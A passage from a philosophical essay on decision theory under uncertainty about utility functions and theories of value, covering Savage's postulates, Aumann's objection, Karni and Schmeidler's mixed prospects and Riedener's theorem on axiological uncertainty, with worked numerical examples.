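The agent seems to think the first event is more likely than the second when $100 is at stake, and less likely when $9 is at stake. Both functions rank sums of money in the same order, so she satisfies P3. Bruno de Finetti, whose method Savage extended, could infer probabilities from bets only if the bettor was neutral about risk. Savage allowed any attitude to risk, as long as it is the same in every state.

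An agent can also satisfy P4 and violate P3. Suppose she gives credence 2/3 to u₁, which equals the number of dollars, and 1/3 to its negative, u₂, on which money is bad. Overall she prefers more money to less. But if u₂ is right, she is better off without a prize, so she prefers no chance of a prize to a bet that she wins only if u₂ is right. By Savage's definition, she thinks an impossible event likelier than one to which she gives credence 1/3. P7 fails too, though Baccelli takes P3 to be the only postulate that fails here. She prefers a bet that pays $80 if u₁ is right and nothing otherwise to both a certain $100 and a certain nothing. Yet she likes that bet less than one that pays $100 if u₁ is right and nothing otherwise.

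Baccelli describes P4 as a condition on the measuring technique, not on rational preference, and the same seems true of P3, since the host isn't confused when she ranks dishes by her guest's tastes. Together, the two postulates allow only candidate utility functions that are positive affine transformations of one another, apart from any that the agent treats as null. Candidates related in this way represent the same preferences, so Savage's theorem covers utility uncertainty only when the agent is certain about every preference that the utility functions represent.

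### Aumann's letter and the remaining problem

The candidates can still differ in scale, and Savage's method then gives the wrong credences. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised the underlying problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze published in a volume of essays (1987). Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci summarise his example in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (2022). A man's wife must undergo a dangerous operation, and he can win $100 by betting either on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He thinks her chance of survival is one half, the same as the chance of heads. He may still bet on her survival, because he would have little use for the money without her. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thinks survival is more likely than heads.

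Aumann argued that the example contains no consequence in Savage's sense, because the value of anything the husband could win depends on the state. But the husband's preferences may not reveal this. In one of Baccelli's versions, he would enjoy every sum of money exactly half as much if his wife died. He would still prefer more money to less, with the same attitude to risk, so he satisfies all seven postulates. He thinks her survival and death are equally likely, so his bets on survival have a weight of 0.5 × 1 and his bets on death have a weight of 0.5 × 0.5. Savage's method therefore gives survival a probability of 2/3.

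The same thing happens with two candidate utility functions. Suppose the host now knows which dishes her guest likes, but not how much he cares about food. His utility function is either u₁ or, if he is a gourmet, u₂ = 3u₁, and her credence in each is 0.5. To find the probability that Savage would attribute to her, we compare bets on the guest with bets on the pointer. Let a good dinner be 1 unit better than a bad one on u₁, and so 3 units better on u₂.

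1. A good dinner only if he is a gourmet adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the value of a bad dinner.
2. A good dinner only if the pointer stops in a region with probability q adds q × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 2q.
3. She is indifferent when q = 0.75, so Savage's method gives "he is a gourmet" a probability of 0.75.
4. The same calculation for u₁ gives 0.5 = 2q, and therefore a probability of 0.25.

Provided that we use the same utility function in both events, the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 predict every choice she makes, but they don't match her beliefs.

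In the extreme case, the agent doesn't care which outcome she gets if some event occurs. Baccelli imagines a political expert who expects a politician to win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won. She bets just like someone who is sure he'll lose, and Savage would assign his victory a probability of 0. Likewise, an agent who gives some credence to a utility function on which all outcomes are equally good can never reveal that credence by betting.

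### Why choices reveal only the products

By the product rule, an agent's credences and units affect her choices only in combination. The general proof is short, and Karni and colleagues give its central formula. Start with credences pᵢ and utility functions uᵢ, and choose any positive number cᵢ for each candidate. Let C be the sum Σ pᵢcᵢ, and define

p′ᵢ = pᵢcᵢ / C  and  u′ᵢ = uᵢ / cᵢ

The new credences add up to 1, and each product p′ᵢu′ᵢ equals pᵢuᵢ / C. The value of every act is therefore its old value divided by C, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Since the numbers cᵢ are arbitrary, we can reach any credences that are positive for the same candidates as before.

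Suppose the agent ranks all acts, including acts that assign lotteries to the candidates. A standard extension of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that two combinations of credences and utility functions give the same ranking only if p′ᵢu′ᵢ = k·pᵢuᵢ + dᵢ, where k is positive and the same for every candidate, and each dᵢ is a constant. Her choices therefore determine the products pᵢuᵢ up to a common multiplier and separate additive constants, but nothing more about her credence in any candidate that affects her choices.

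To see this with the chilli, let the gap be the utility of serving chilli minus the utility of serving mild curry.

| | Guest loves chilli | Guest hates chilli |
|---|---|---|
| First host: credence and gap | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and −2 |
| Second host: credence and gap | 0.2 and 2.5 | 0.8 and −1.25 |
| Product, for both hosts | 0.5 | −1 |

One host thinks that the guest is as likely to love chilli as to hate it, and that a ruined dinner would be twice as bad as a missed treat. The other is fairly sure that the guest hates chilli, but thinks a missed treat would be twice as bad as a ruined dinner. Both order the curry, because the products add up to −0.5 for each of them, and they would agree about every other instruction to the waiter.

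The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only if we require one utility function for all states, and the postulates don't imply that requirement. Baccelli notes that without it, any probability function that gives a positive probability to every non-null event can represent the same preferences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the unique probability also depends on which outcomes we treat as constant.

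A currency example shows how this can happen. An investor thinks a euro is equally likely to be worth one dollar or two, and she cares only about dollars. If we treat dollar prizes as constant, her bets imply a probability of 1/2 for each exchange rate. If we treat euro prizes as constant, she would rather win a euro when it is worth two dollars, so her bets imply a probability of 2/3 for the higher rate. Garrabrant's example of the human and the chicken involves the same choice of what to hold fixed.

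Giving up expected utility doesn't remove the difficulty. Baccelli points out that P3 and P4, or conditions like them, appear in most theorems that allow violations of independence or less precise beliefs. Many of those theorems also rely on acts that have the same consequence in every state, which lose their meaning when the value of a consequence varies with the state.

### Writing the utility function into the consequence

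Savage replied to Aumann by describing the consequences differently. For the husband, winning $50 with his wife alive and winning $50 with his wife dead are two consequences with different utilities. In the same way, the host could distinguish "chilli for a guest who loves it" from "chilli for a guest who hates it". Each description includes the guest's utility function, so the consequence's value no longer varies with the state, and the violations of P3 and P4 disappear.

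But under the new description, most of the acts that Savage's framework requires are impossible, not just unavailable. If we ignore the pointer, the two dishes and two possible tastes give four consequences and two states, and therefore sixteen acts. Only four of these can occur. One of the impossible acts, for example, assigns "chilli for a guest who loves it" to the state in which he hates it. The constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state, are all impossible too, and Savage uses preferences between them to define preferences between consequences.

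*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways to deal with such incoherent acts and finds that each limits what we can learn about beliefs from experiments on choice. Baccelli objects that the new description rules out state-dependent utility, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that a person's utility for money depends on her health. P3 and P4 also hold by construction under this description, even though they were supposed to be conditions that someone's preferences might fail to meet.

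Using utility functions as states also raises a practical difficulty. The waiter can ask the guest whether he loves chilli and then carry out the host's instruction, but nobody can settle a bet on whether a chicken's life is worth as much as a human's. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues argue more generally, in *States and Contingencies*, that specifying states so fully that they resolve all uncertainty is very useful to theorists, but may make preferences between acts defined on those states impossible to observe, even in principle. They propose using contingencies instead, which can leave some uncertainty unresolved. That would keep the bets observable, but it would not help us find the agent's credence in any particular utility function if the contingencies leave open which one is right.

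### Karni and Schmeidler's second set of preferences

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, found a way to avoid the impossible acts. Their agent has her ordinary preferences between acts, and also a second set of preferences, between mixed prospects, the gambles over pairs that Houlding also used. The host might compare two of them:

- a 70% chance that the guest loves chilli and gets it, and a 30% chance that he hates it and gets the mild curry;
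- a 40% chance that he loves chilli and gets the curry, and a 60% chance that he hates it and gets the curry.

Neither contains an impossible pair. The stated probabilities also replace her own credences, so her answers can depend only on how good she thinks each pair is.

Karni and Schmeidler assume that both sets of preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and they connect the two with a consistency axiom. The axiom applies to any two mixed prospects that give every state a positive probability and differ only in what happens in one state. We turn each prospect into an act by keeping the relative chances of the prizes within every state. The agent must rank the two acts as she ranks the two prospects, unless she thinks the state in which they differ has no chance of occurring. For example, the host must have the same preferences about what to serve a guest who loves chilli whether she is ordering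 dinner or comparing mixed prospects.

The proof uses each assumption in turn:

1. By the vNM theorem, the preferences between mixed prospects give a utility u(o, i) to every pair of an outcome o and a candidate i. This utility is unique up to a single positive affine transformation, with one multiplier and one constant for all pairs.
2. The preferences between acts give every pair a value w(o, i), which combines the agent's credence with her utility. Here the multiplier is common to all candidates, but each candidate can have its own constant.
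3. By consistency, u and w represent the same preferences within any one candidate. So w(o, i) = cᵢ · u(o, i) + dᵢ, where cᵢ is positive. For a candidate with no chance of being right, cᵢ is 0.
4. The constants dᵢ don't affect the ranking of acts. Dividing each cᵢ by their sum gives the credence pᵢ, and the agent ranks acts by Σ pᵢ · EUᵢ, with every EUᵢ on the scale from step 1.

Suppose the host's answers about mixed prospects put chilli for a guest who loves it at 1, curry for a guest who hates chilli at 0.8, curry for a guest who loves chilli at 0.6, and chilli for a guest who hates it at 0. Serving chilli then gains 0.4 if he loves it and loses 0.8 if he hates it. To find her credences, we offer her an ordinary act. The waiter will bring chilli if the guest loves it, but if he hates it there is still a chance r that the waiter brings chilli by mistake. Suppose that she is indifferent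 between this act and a certain mild curry when r is 1/2. Then

p₁ × 0.4 = p₂ × 1/2 × 0.8

so the credences are equal. If she were indifferent at r = 1/8, her credences would be 0.2 and 0.8. The act alone could not distinguish the two hosts in the earlier table, but their answers about mixed prospects do.

Because the same multiplier and constant apply to all pairs, both levels and units of the resulting utility are comparable across the candidates. The probabilities are unique if the agent has some strict preference between mixed prospects within every state. If all outcomes are equally good on one candidate, her credence in it remains undetermined. This matters little, because such a candidate adds the same amount to every act and the theorem still fixes the relative credences of the others.

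The consistency axiom compares preferences only within a candidate, so an agent can satisfy it while using different scales in the two sets of preferences. Suppose the host has equal credences and, when ordering dinner, treats a ruined meal as twice as bad as a missed treat. If she treats them as equally bad when comparing mixed prospects, she still satisfies the axiom, but the theorem assigns her credences of 1/3 and 2/3. It recovers her beliefs only if we also assume that her answers about mixed prospects express the values she acts on.

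Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, used less demanding comparisons. They required the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with her preferences under one hypothetical probability distribution over the states. But a single distribution brings back the original problem, because her preferences under it reveal only the products of probability and utility. Karni and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities in this model depend on the arbitrary choice of the hypothetical distribution. They say they realised only in retrospect that the earlier paper, with its full range of mixed prospects, did identify the agent's beliefs. A generalised version of that paper, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), appeared some 35 years after the original. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under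 Axiological Uncertainty*, applies theorems of this kind to theories of value.

### Preferences that nobody can act on

As with Houlding's questions, the main objection to mixed prospects is that an agent can't choose between them. Baccelli makes this precise by grouping the prospects according to the probabilities they assign to the states. In one group, the probabilities match the agent's actual credences, and her preferences within that group can be ordinary choices. Within any other group, we can ask what she would choose if she had those credences instead. But the theorem also needs comparisons between groups, and she couldn't face these as choices whatever she believed. For example, the host has to say whether chilli for a guest who certainly loves it is better than curry for a guest who certainly hates chilli.

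Karni and Schmeidler accepted that such a choice is hard to imagine, but they thought the comparison itself conceivable. Their example is a football fan deciding whether to watch a game in the stadium or on television. Before she sees the forecast, she can easily say what she would do if the chance of rain were 15%. It is stranger to ask whether she would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home in the sunshine, but she probably has an answer. They also noted that people often make choices that change the probabilities of states. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her chances of being alive next week, and so reveals a preference between prospects with different probabilities of survival.

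This defence applies to some cases of utility uncertainty but not to others. Someone who decides whether to cultivate a taste for opera can change which utility function will describe her. But the host cannot make her guest love chilli by ordering it, and no choice affects how much a chicken's life is worth. Where people can influence the state, their bets are also a poorer guide to their beliefs. Baccelli uses Drèze's example of an archer who can win $100 by missing a target. The archer may accept the bet because he intends to miss, however good he thinks his aim is.

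Baccelli nonetheless defends mixed prospects, because he thinks any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choice. Savage needed to assume that a prize is equally good in every state, which is itself a comparison between pairs such as "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies". If we reject such comparisons as meaningless, we can't treat Savage's probabilities as a record of belief either. This reply seems right, and it applies equally to the convention of scaling every candidate from 0 to 1.

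*Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) proposes another repair for cases where the available consequences vary with the state, such as a risk of death. It lets the agent make hypothetical choices of the probabilities of states in a decision tree. A consequence that occurs in several states then has the same utility in each. The agent must again consider choices she will never face.

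One could also stop trying to separate credences from utilities. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that Savage's axioms without P4 still yield a sum over states, in which each term combines probability and utility. The agent can also learn from evidence. If a clue is four times as likely under one candidate utility function as under another, she multiplies the first candidate's term by four relative to the second's, without knowing how much of either term is credence. Economists likewise cannot separate credence from utility when they infer people's uncertain future tastes from their choices between menus.

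This is enough to predict what an agent will do, but not to advise her. An agent who doesn't know how to weigh the candidates has no settled terms. If she has settled preferences between acts and takes her credences from evidence, she can divide each term by the credence to recover the scale. For instance, a host who knows that half of all guests love chilli, and who accepts the waiter's error at r = 1/2, must regard a ruined dinner as twice as bad as a missed treat. But she has then derived the scale from her preferences, so she cannot also use it to justify them.

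### Uncertainty about one's own preferences

Philosophers have adapted Savage's formula to an agent who doesn't know what she prefers. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that such uncertainty is possible and should play the same role in decisions as uncertainty about facts. One of its arguments is that if a person's preference for one thing over another slowly weakens until it reverses, it is rational at some points for her to be unsure which she prefers. The paper then weights expected utilities by the agent's probabilities for the possible utility functions, using a single probability function for both facts and preferences.

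In one of the paper's examples, Katherine is unsure whether she wants another child. The paper notes that following the more probable preference can be a mistake if the less probable one would be much stronger. Suppose her credence that she wants another child is 0.6, and a preference against having one would be twice as strong. The weighted sum then counts 0.6 for having the child and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 against. This result depends on what "twice as strong" means, which the vNM axioms don't define when the two strengths belong to different utility functions.

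The paper offers two ways to define them. The first follows a proposal by the philosopher Jacob Ross about moral theories. Frustrating a stronger preference warrants more disappointment, so we can compare preferences by how much disappointment they would warrant. The second relies on the idea that a single person assesses all her possible preferences from one standpoint, and so already thinks of them on one scale. This is plausible for someone who wonders whether she wants a thing greatly or only slightly, because those words already compare strengths. But then her hypotheses contain more than vNM utility functions do, and the scale comes from this extra content rather than from the analogy with Savage.

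Like Savage, *Averaging over Uncertain Utility Functions* assumes that the agent's options don't affect the probabilities in the sum. It suggests using other forms of decision theory where preferences depend on facts or actions, as they sometimes may. This may apply to Katherine, since having a child could change what she wants. She would then have to compare levels of utility as well as units, like the woman thinking of moving to the country.

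## Uncertainty between theories of what is valuable

Katherine can assume that each of her possible preferences would be her own. Someone who is unsure whether beauty matters apart from anybody's welfare has no such shared standpoint, because her question isn't about herself. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes and lotteries are better than which others. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) describes Raphael, whose only pill could relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey, Baldwin. Raphael takes seriously one axiology on which human pain counts for so much more that he should help Martha, and another on which he should help Baldwin. The true axiology determines which act is in fact better, but we can also ask which is better given Raphael's uncertainty. We'll call an ordering of all options by that second standard the overall ranking.

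Riedener argues that the overall ranking follows the combined value. Many philosophers doubt that this claim makes sense. James Hudson imagined an agent who measures pleasure in "hedons" and self-realisation in "reals", and is unsure which of the two is the only thing of value. She is certain that one of them is worthless, so Hudson concluded that she has no common measure for them. John Broome thinks that averaging an amount of welfare with an amount of welfare per person would be like averaging a distance with a speed. Riedener therefore uses axioms both to explain what it means to compare value between theories and to show that the sum is the right rule.

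### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many theories and outcomes. The overall ranking covers all mixed prospects, each of which assigns a probability to every theory-outcome pair. The probabilities for one theory sum to the credence in it, and dividing them by that sum gives the lottery the agent faces if the theory is true. Gustafsson (2024), reviewing the book, states the view in terms of the agent's own credences. Riedener also allows the credences that the agent's evidence warrants, and the theorem is the same either way.

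The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each theory's ranking of lotteries satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The overall ranking of mixed prospects satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The overall ranking satisfies a Pareto condition. Take two mixed prospects with the same credences. If they are equally good on every theory with positive credence, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all those theories and better on at least one, it is better overall.

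The axioms for the overall ranking give us a function U, which assigns a number U(i, o) to each pair of a theory i and an outcome o. A mixed prospect is better overall when its expected U is higher. But the axioms leave U uninterpreted, because they don't connect its numbers with how good any theory takes the outcomes to be. In his thesis, Riedener mentions the view that one option is better than another if it has the greater expected disvalue. Someone who ranked options that way would satisfy all four axioms, and her U would be the theories' values with a minus sign in front. The Pareto condition rules her out, and the proof shows how:

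1. By the vNM theorem, each theory i has a utility function uᵢ that represents its ranking of lotteries.
2. By the same theorem, the overall ranking has a function U on pairs, unique up to one positive affine transformation for all pairs together.
3. Consider only prospects in which theory i has a credence of 1. The Pareto condition requires the overall ranking to order them exactly as theory i does.
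4. U(i, ·) and uᵢ therefore represent the same ranking of lotteries. By the uniqueness clause, U(i, o) = kᵢ · uᵢ(o) + cᵢ, where kᵢ is positive.
5. A prospect with credences pᵢ therefore has the overall value Σ pᵢ · (kᵢ · EUᵢ + cᵢ).

We reached the same formula when we gave Boutilier's program preferences between all mixed prospects. There, cᵢ was the value of the worst outcome and kᵢ was the difference in value between the best and the worst. Riedener defines the value of an outcome o on theory i, on a scale common to all the theories, as U(i, o). With this definition, the formula in step 5 becomes the credence-weighted sum of expected values.

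For example, suppose a donor has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which only welfare has value and 0.2 in one on which only beauty does. She can fund a hospital or protect a landscape, and the two are equally good overall. The hospital's advantage on the welfare theory, times 0.8, must then equal the landscape's advantage on the beauty theory, times 0.2. On Riedener's definition, this equality is all it means to say that protecting the landscape matters four times as much if the beauty theory is true as funding the hospital does if the welfare theory is true.

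The book's basic theorem takes credences as given. Riedener's article *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) uses Karni and Schmeidler's theorem to derive them as well. The derivation still needs mixed prospects with stated probabilities, and one might ask what it means for a theory of value to have a probability of exactly 1/2. Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true theory with a quantum device, so that the probabilities describe the device.

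### The demon's button

Step 3 uses the Pareto condition only where the agent is certain of one theory, and the rest of the condition follows from the formula in step 5. The argument therefore relies mainly on the axioms for mixed prospects. For example, a rule that weights each theory by the square of its credence always satisfies the Pareto condition, and it satisfies all four axioms among prospects with the same credences. It violates the axioms only when we compare or mix prospects with different credences. A theory's weight has to be its credence times a constant because the axioms also apply to those comparisons and mixtures.

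Riedener defends the use of such unusual prospects, beginning with those whose outcome depends on which theory is true. No ordinary act benefits an animal if all welfare has value and a person if only human welfare does, but we can imagine a button that does this, built by a trustworthy demon who knows the true theory. The story is odd but coherent, unlike the act in Savage's framework that leads to a hike in the rain on a sunny day. Riedener even thinks that an account of the overall ranking would have a drawback if it could not rank the button.

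The button shows that these prospects are possible, but not that there is a fact about how good each one is. It also doesn't help with prospects that differ in their credences, because pressing it leaves the agent as unsure as before. Riedener accepts that nobody can choose between such prospects, but thinks we can still compare them. He thinks it is better to benefit an animal when we are certain that its welfare has value than when we are certain that only human welfare does. This judgment is plausible, but it already requires comparing values between theories, so Hudson and Broome would not accept it.

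Choices that someone could really face also support weights proportional to credence. Suppose the donor has equal credences in the two theories, weights theories by the squares of her credences, and is about to study an argument. She thinks she will find it convincing with probability 0.8 if the welfare theory is true and 0.2 if the beauty theory is. On a scale she accepts, funding the hospital would gain 1 on the welfare theory and protecting the landscape would gain 8 on the beauty theory. She plans what to do if the argument convinces her. The hospital scores 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 and the landscape 0.25 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.4, so she plans to protect the landscape. When the argument does convince her, her credences become 0.8 and 0.2. The hospital now scores 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 and the landscape 0.04 × 8 = 0.32, so she funds the hospital, abandoning the plan she made for this situation. If she weighted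 theories by her credences, she would keep to the plan. This argument does not determine the constants kᵢ.

### Caution about value

Riedener defines differences in value within a single theory in the same way as differences between theories. Suppose a theory assigns three outcomes values of 0, 1 and 4, but ranks prospects by the expected square root of value. Raising one possible outcome from 0 to 1 then improves a prospect as much as raising an equally likely one from 1 to 4. On Riedener's definition, the two differences in value are equal, so the outcomes really have values of 0, 1 and 2.

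He treats this as a useful stipulation, since "3.7 times as good" has no exact meaning in ordinary language. One could instead call two differences equal if they count the same when they occur at different times. That might work within a theory, but to compare theories we would have to imagine the welfare theory being true in one century and the beauty theory in the next.

An agent can still be cautious between theories by taking the square root of an option's expected value on each theory and averaging the results. We have already seen that this rule violates independence. Riedener's case against it involves two outcomes, x and y, and equal credences in two theories. Here x is the protected landscape and y is the funded hospital.

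| | Welfare theory | Beauty theory | Average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape (x) | 0 | 31 | 15.5 | 2.78 |
| Hospital (y) | 30 | 0 | 15 | 2.74 |
| Coin toss between them | 15 | 15.5 | 15.25 | 3.91 |

The cautious rule ranks the landscape above the hospital, so the independence axiom requires it to rank the landscape above a coin toss between the two. Instead, it ranks the coin toss above both.

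The donor might reply that this is the point of caution, because the coin toss gives her a fair chance of doing good whichever theory is true. Riedener gives the standard answer that people whose preferences seem to break independence because they care about chances can count the chance as part of the outcome. Protecting the landscape after a fair toss then differs from protecting it outright. This helps if one of the theories values fair chances, but the donor's theories value welfare and beauty, and a fair chance for a theory is neither. She would have to reject independence itself, as some decision theorists do, and Riedener's theorem gives her no new reason to accept it.

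She could also apply the square root to each outcome before taking any expectation. This satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition. Suppose she is certain of the welfare theory and can choose between an outcome worth 20 and an even gamble between outcomes worth 10 and 31. The gamble is better on that theory because its expected value is 20.5. But the average of its square roots is about 4.37, which is less than the square root of 20, about 4.47, so she rejects it.

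Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued against a Pareto condition for people. In Riedener's illustration of their argument, Antonio and Leonore can each have 20 units of good, or a coin toss can give 31 to one of them and 10 to the other. The toss gives each an expected 20.5 units, but it is certain to leave them unequal, so an egalitarian may reject it. Riedener finds no parallel for theories. If an option is worth 31 on one theory and 10 on another, that difference doesn't leave one person with less than another.

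### Following the most probable theory

A simpler rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. Edward Gracely has endorsed this rule, which is attractive because it needs no comparisons between theories. But suppose the donor has a credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory and 0.4 in the beauty theory. Two hospital designs would help patients equally, and one is much more beautiful. My Favourite Theory treats them as equally good, which violates the Pareto condition, since the beautiful design is better on one theory and no worse on the other.

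The natural way to repair My Favourite Theory is to let the other theories break ties. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version that respects a condition like Pareto. Riedener shows that adding the Pareto condition to My Favourite Theory makes it violate continuity. His example uses credences of 2/3 and 1/3, and the following case has the structure he describes.

| | Welfare theory (2/3) | Beauty theory (1/3) |
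|---|---|---|
| Build the hospital on derelict land and spare a meadow | 1 | 1 |
| Build the hospital on the meadow | 1 | 0 |
| Clear the meadow and never build the hospital | 0 | 0 |

The tie-break ranks building the hospital on derelict land above building it on the meadow, and the welfare theory ranks building it on the meadow above clearing the meadow and building nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any chance of losing the hospital, however small, makes the gamble worse on the welfare theory, so the beauty theory cannot affect the ranking. The donor would therefore destroy the meadow to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance that the hospital is never built.

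A defender could accept this result, because the rule is meant to give one theory absolute priority. But that priority is harder to justify when it depends on how we count theories, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty*. If the donor splits the welfare theory into two versions that differ in a detail irrelevant to hospitals, with a credence of 0.3 in each, her favourite theory becomes the beauty theory, at 0.4. The split doesn't change the combined value, provided both versions have the same scale.

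Riedener also uses the theorem against less exact rules. Alexander Guerrero, for instance, proposed that someone who doesn't know whether a thing has moral value shouldn't destroy it unless something of substantial moral significance compels her to. Such a rule must either agree with a weighted sum in every case or break one of the assumptions. If it breaks one, the rule may still be right, but its defender has to say which assumption is false.

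### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

Andrew Sepielli has objected that defining comparisons between theories in this way assumes that it is rational to maximise the sum. Riedener replies that the definition excludes only the possibility that one theory always counts for more, or less, than its credence and values warrant. Before any comparison is defined, Step 5 has already excluded caution and My Favourite Theory, leaving only a sum with a multiplier and a constant for each theory.

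Riedener is right that the argument isn't circular. But the theorem doesn't determine what the multipliers should be, which was the original difficulty. In the earlier example of two hypotheses about a human life and a chicken's, someone who saves a thousand chickens rather than one human can satisfy all of Riedener's assumptions, and so can someone with the same credences who saves the human. On his definition, each maximises expected value on the scale that her own ranking implies, so the theorem can't show that either is mistaken.

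It can, however, make an agent's judgments consistent with one another. The donor who was indifferent at credences of 0.8 and 0.2 has committed herself to a ratio of four. If her credences become equal, she must protect the landscape. She can also use the same ratio to work out what to do in cases where she has no intuition.

Riedener denies that an agent may choose the ratio as she likes. He takes the overall ranking to consist of facts about what is better given her uncertainty, not simply her preferences, and these facts may have an explanation. He defends a constructivist account, on which the comparisons result from ideally reasonable deliberation about what to do when uncertain. The axioms don't guarantee that this deliberation will reach a definite answer about the human and the chickens, but if it does, it provides the scale that the theorem describes.

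William MacAskill has objected that the definition reverses the order of explanation, since one option is better than another because of how the values compare. Riedener answers that his definition identifies the two facts and doesn't say that either explains the other. He adds that anyone who wants the comparison to come first must explain what "four times as good" means without referring to choices under uncertainty, and that any other definition would face the same objection. One alternative is to build the scale into the theories. Many welfare theories would then share the same ranking but differ in how much value they give welfare, and an agent would divide her credence between them. Riedener regards this as compatible with his theorem. It replaces the question about multipliers with one about credences, which is no easier to answer.

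In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg criticise the whole method. They argue that representation theorems neither establish what an agent's beliefs and utilities are nor justify the rule that she should maximise expected utility. One reason is that a theorem shows only that we can describe her preferences as maximising an expectation, and other descriptions may fit just as well. For example, the theory with values of 0, 1 and 4 and a square-root rule ranks every prospect the same way as the theory with values of 0, 1 and 2 and no square roots. Under Riedener's definition, we use the simpler description.

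On Riedener's definition, "maximise expected value" has no content beyond the axioms and the Pareto condition. Riedener can accept this, because he never offers the definition as an analysis of what people already mean by value. But the theorem therefore can't support the axioms. Anyone who doubts that independence should govern uncertainty about value will have the same doubt about the expected-value sum.

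### Whether uncertainty about value should matter at all

Some philosophers deny that an agent should hedge between theories of value. Brian Weatherson considers someone who thinks that eating meat is probably harmless but possibly very bad. He argues that if she turns down a steak for that reason, she acts out of concern for "morality, whatever it is" rather than for animals, and he finds this motive perverse. He thinks uncertainty about facts should affect what she does, but a mere probability that eating meat is immoral should not.

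Riedener replies that the overall ranking evaluates acts and doesn't prescribe motives. If it is bad to act from an abstract concern for morality, we can treat acting from that motive as a separate option with a lower value. Weatherson might instead mean that an uncertain agent should act on whatever she cares about directly, but she may care about several things that conflict. Riedener also points out that much may be at stake in decisions about global poverty or the survival of humanity, so it would be strange to run a serious risk of disaster to avoid an unattractive motive.

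Elizabeth Harman objects with the case of a member of a Mafia family who is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family needs protection. She argues that he is to blame if he does so, however sincere his belief, and that moral beliefs therefore don't usually determine how someone should act. Riedener doubts that we know enough to blame him. He also thinks blame is irrelevant to an agent who wants to do good, because she still has to decide whether a small risk of doing something terrible is worse than a large risk of doing something slightly bad.

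Harman's example is more relevant to the theorem than this reply suggests. Step 3 requires an agent who is certain of a theory to follow it, whether or not it is true. Anyone who thinks the Mafia member should refuse to kill, in every sense of "should", rejects the Pareto condition in the one case the proof uses. Riedener answers that there are two standards. The killing is wrong by the standard of the true theory, while the overall ranking concerns only what is better in light of the agent's uncertainty. He and Harman disagree about whether we need this second standard.

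### Theories that break the axioms

The theorem covers only theories that themselves satisfy the vNM axioms, and some plausible theories don't. If welfare has value and a world could contain happy beings forever, that world may be infinitely good. Any chance of it, however small, would then be better than any finite good, which violates continuity. Continuity also fails if welfare has absolute priority over beauty, so that beauty only breaks ties, or if a theory ignores every outcome with a probability below some threshold. Riedener restricts the theorem to theories without these features. He thinks the excluded theories are comparatively implausible, at least for finite worlds.

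Completeness fails more often. Riedener uses a familiar comparison between a successful musician's life and a successful lawyer's. Suppose neither life seems better. If they were exactly equally good, any improvement to the musician's life would make it the better one. But one more successful concert in place of a dull evening with a migraine doesn't seem enough to do that. So it seems that neither life is better and that they aren't equally good.

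Riedener thinks we should give at least some credence to theories that break the axioms. Someone certain of such a theory should follow it, and her overall ranking would then break the axioms too. Because nobody can be certain that all such theories are false, he concludes that the vNM axioms can't be general requirements on rational preference: "Their mere doubtfulness implies their strict falsity." This limits his own argument, because the theorem doesn't cover an agent who gives any credence to these theories. For her, the sum can at best combine the theories that do satisfy the axioms.

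The theorem is also of little use to an agent who is unsure how to respond to her uncertainty between theories. Suppose she is undecided between the combined value and My Favourite Theory. She could apply the theorem again only if both rules satisfied the vNM axioms, and My Favourite Theory with a tie-break doesn't. The theorem itself implies that any rival to the combined value that does satisfy the axioms violates the Pareto condition.

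Riedener doesn't think that this makes reflection pointless. We follow advice about how much protein to eat without being certain of it. He also cites the statistician I. J. Good's result that free evidence never lowers the expected value of the best available choice. If reflecting on uncertainty is like gathering evidence, it should be worthwhile too. But he grants that Good's result assumes an agent who maximises expected value, so it can't be a neutral reason to maximise expected value.

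### What remains without completeness

Completeness can also fail between theories, even if each theory is complete. The donor may find that the hospital's value on the welfare theory and the landscape's value on the beauty theory are neither equal nor clearly different, and that making the landscape slightly more beautiful wouldn't change this. A sceptic like Hudson would say that values can never be compared across theories. The overall ranking would then order two options only when no two theories with positive credence rank them in opposite orders.

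Several theorems do not assume completeness. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved one in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995), and Robert Nau proved another in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006). Both represent an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions, and she prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. In Nau's version, each function can assign the same outcome different utilities in different states. Riedener points to this version because theories of value can be treated as the states.

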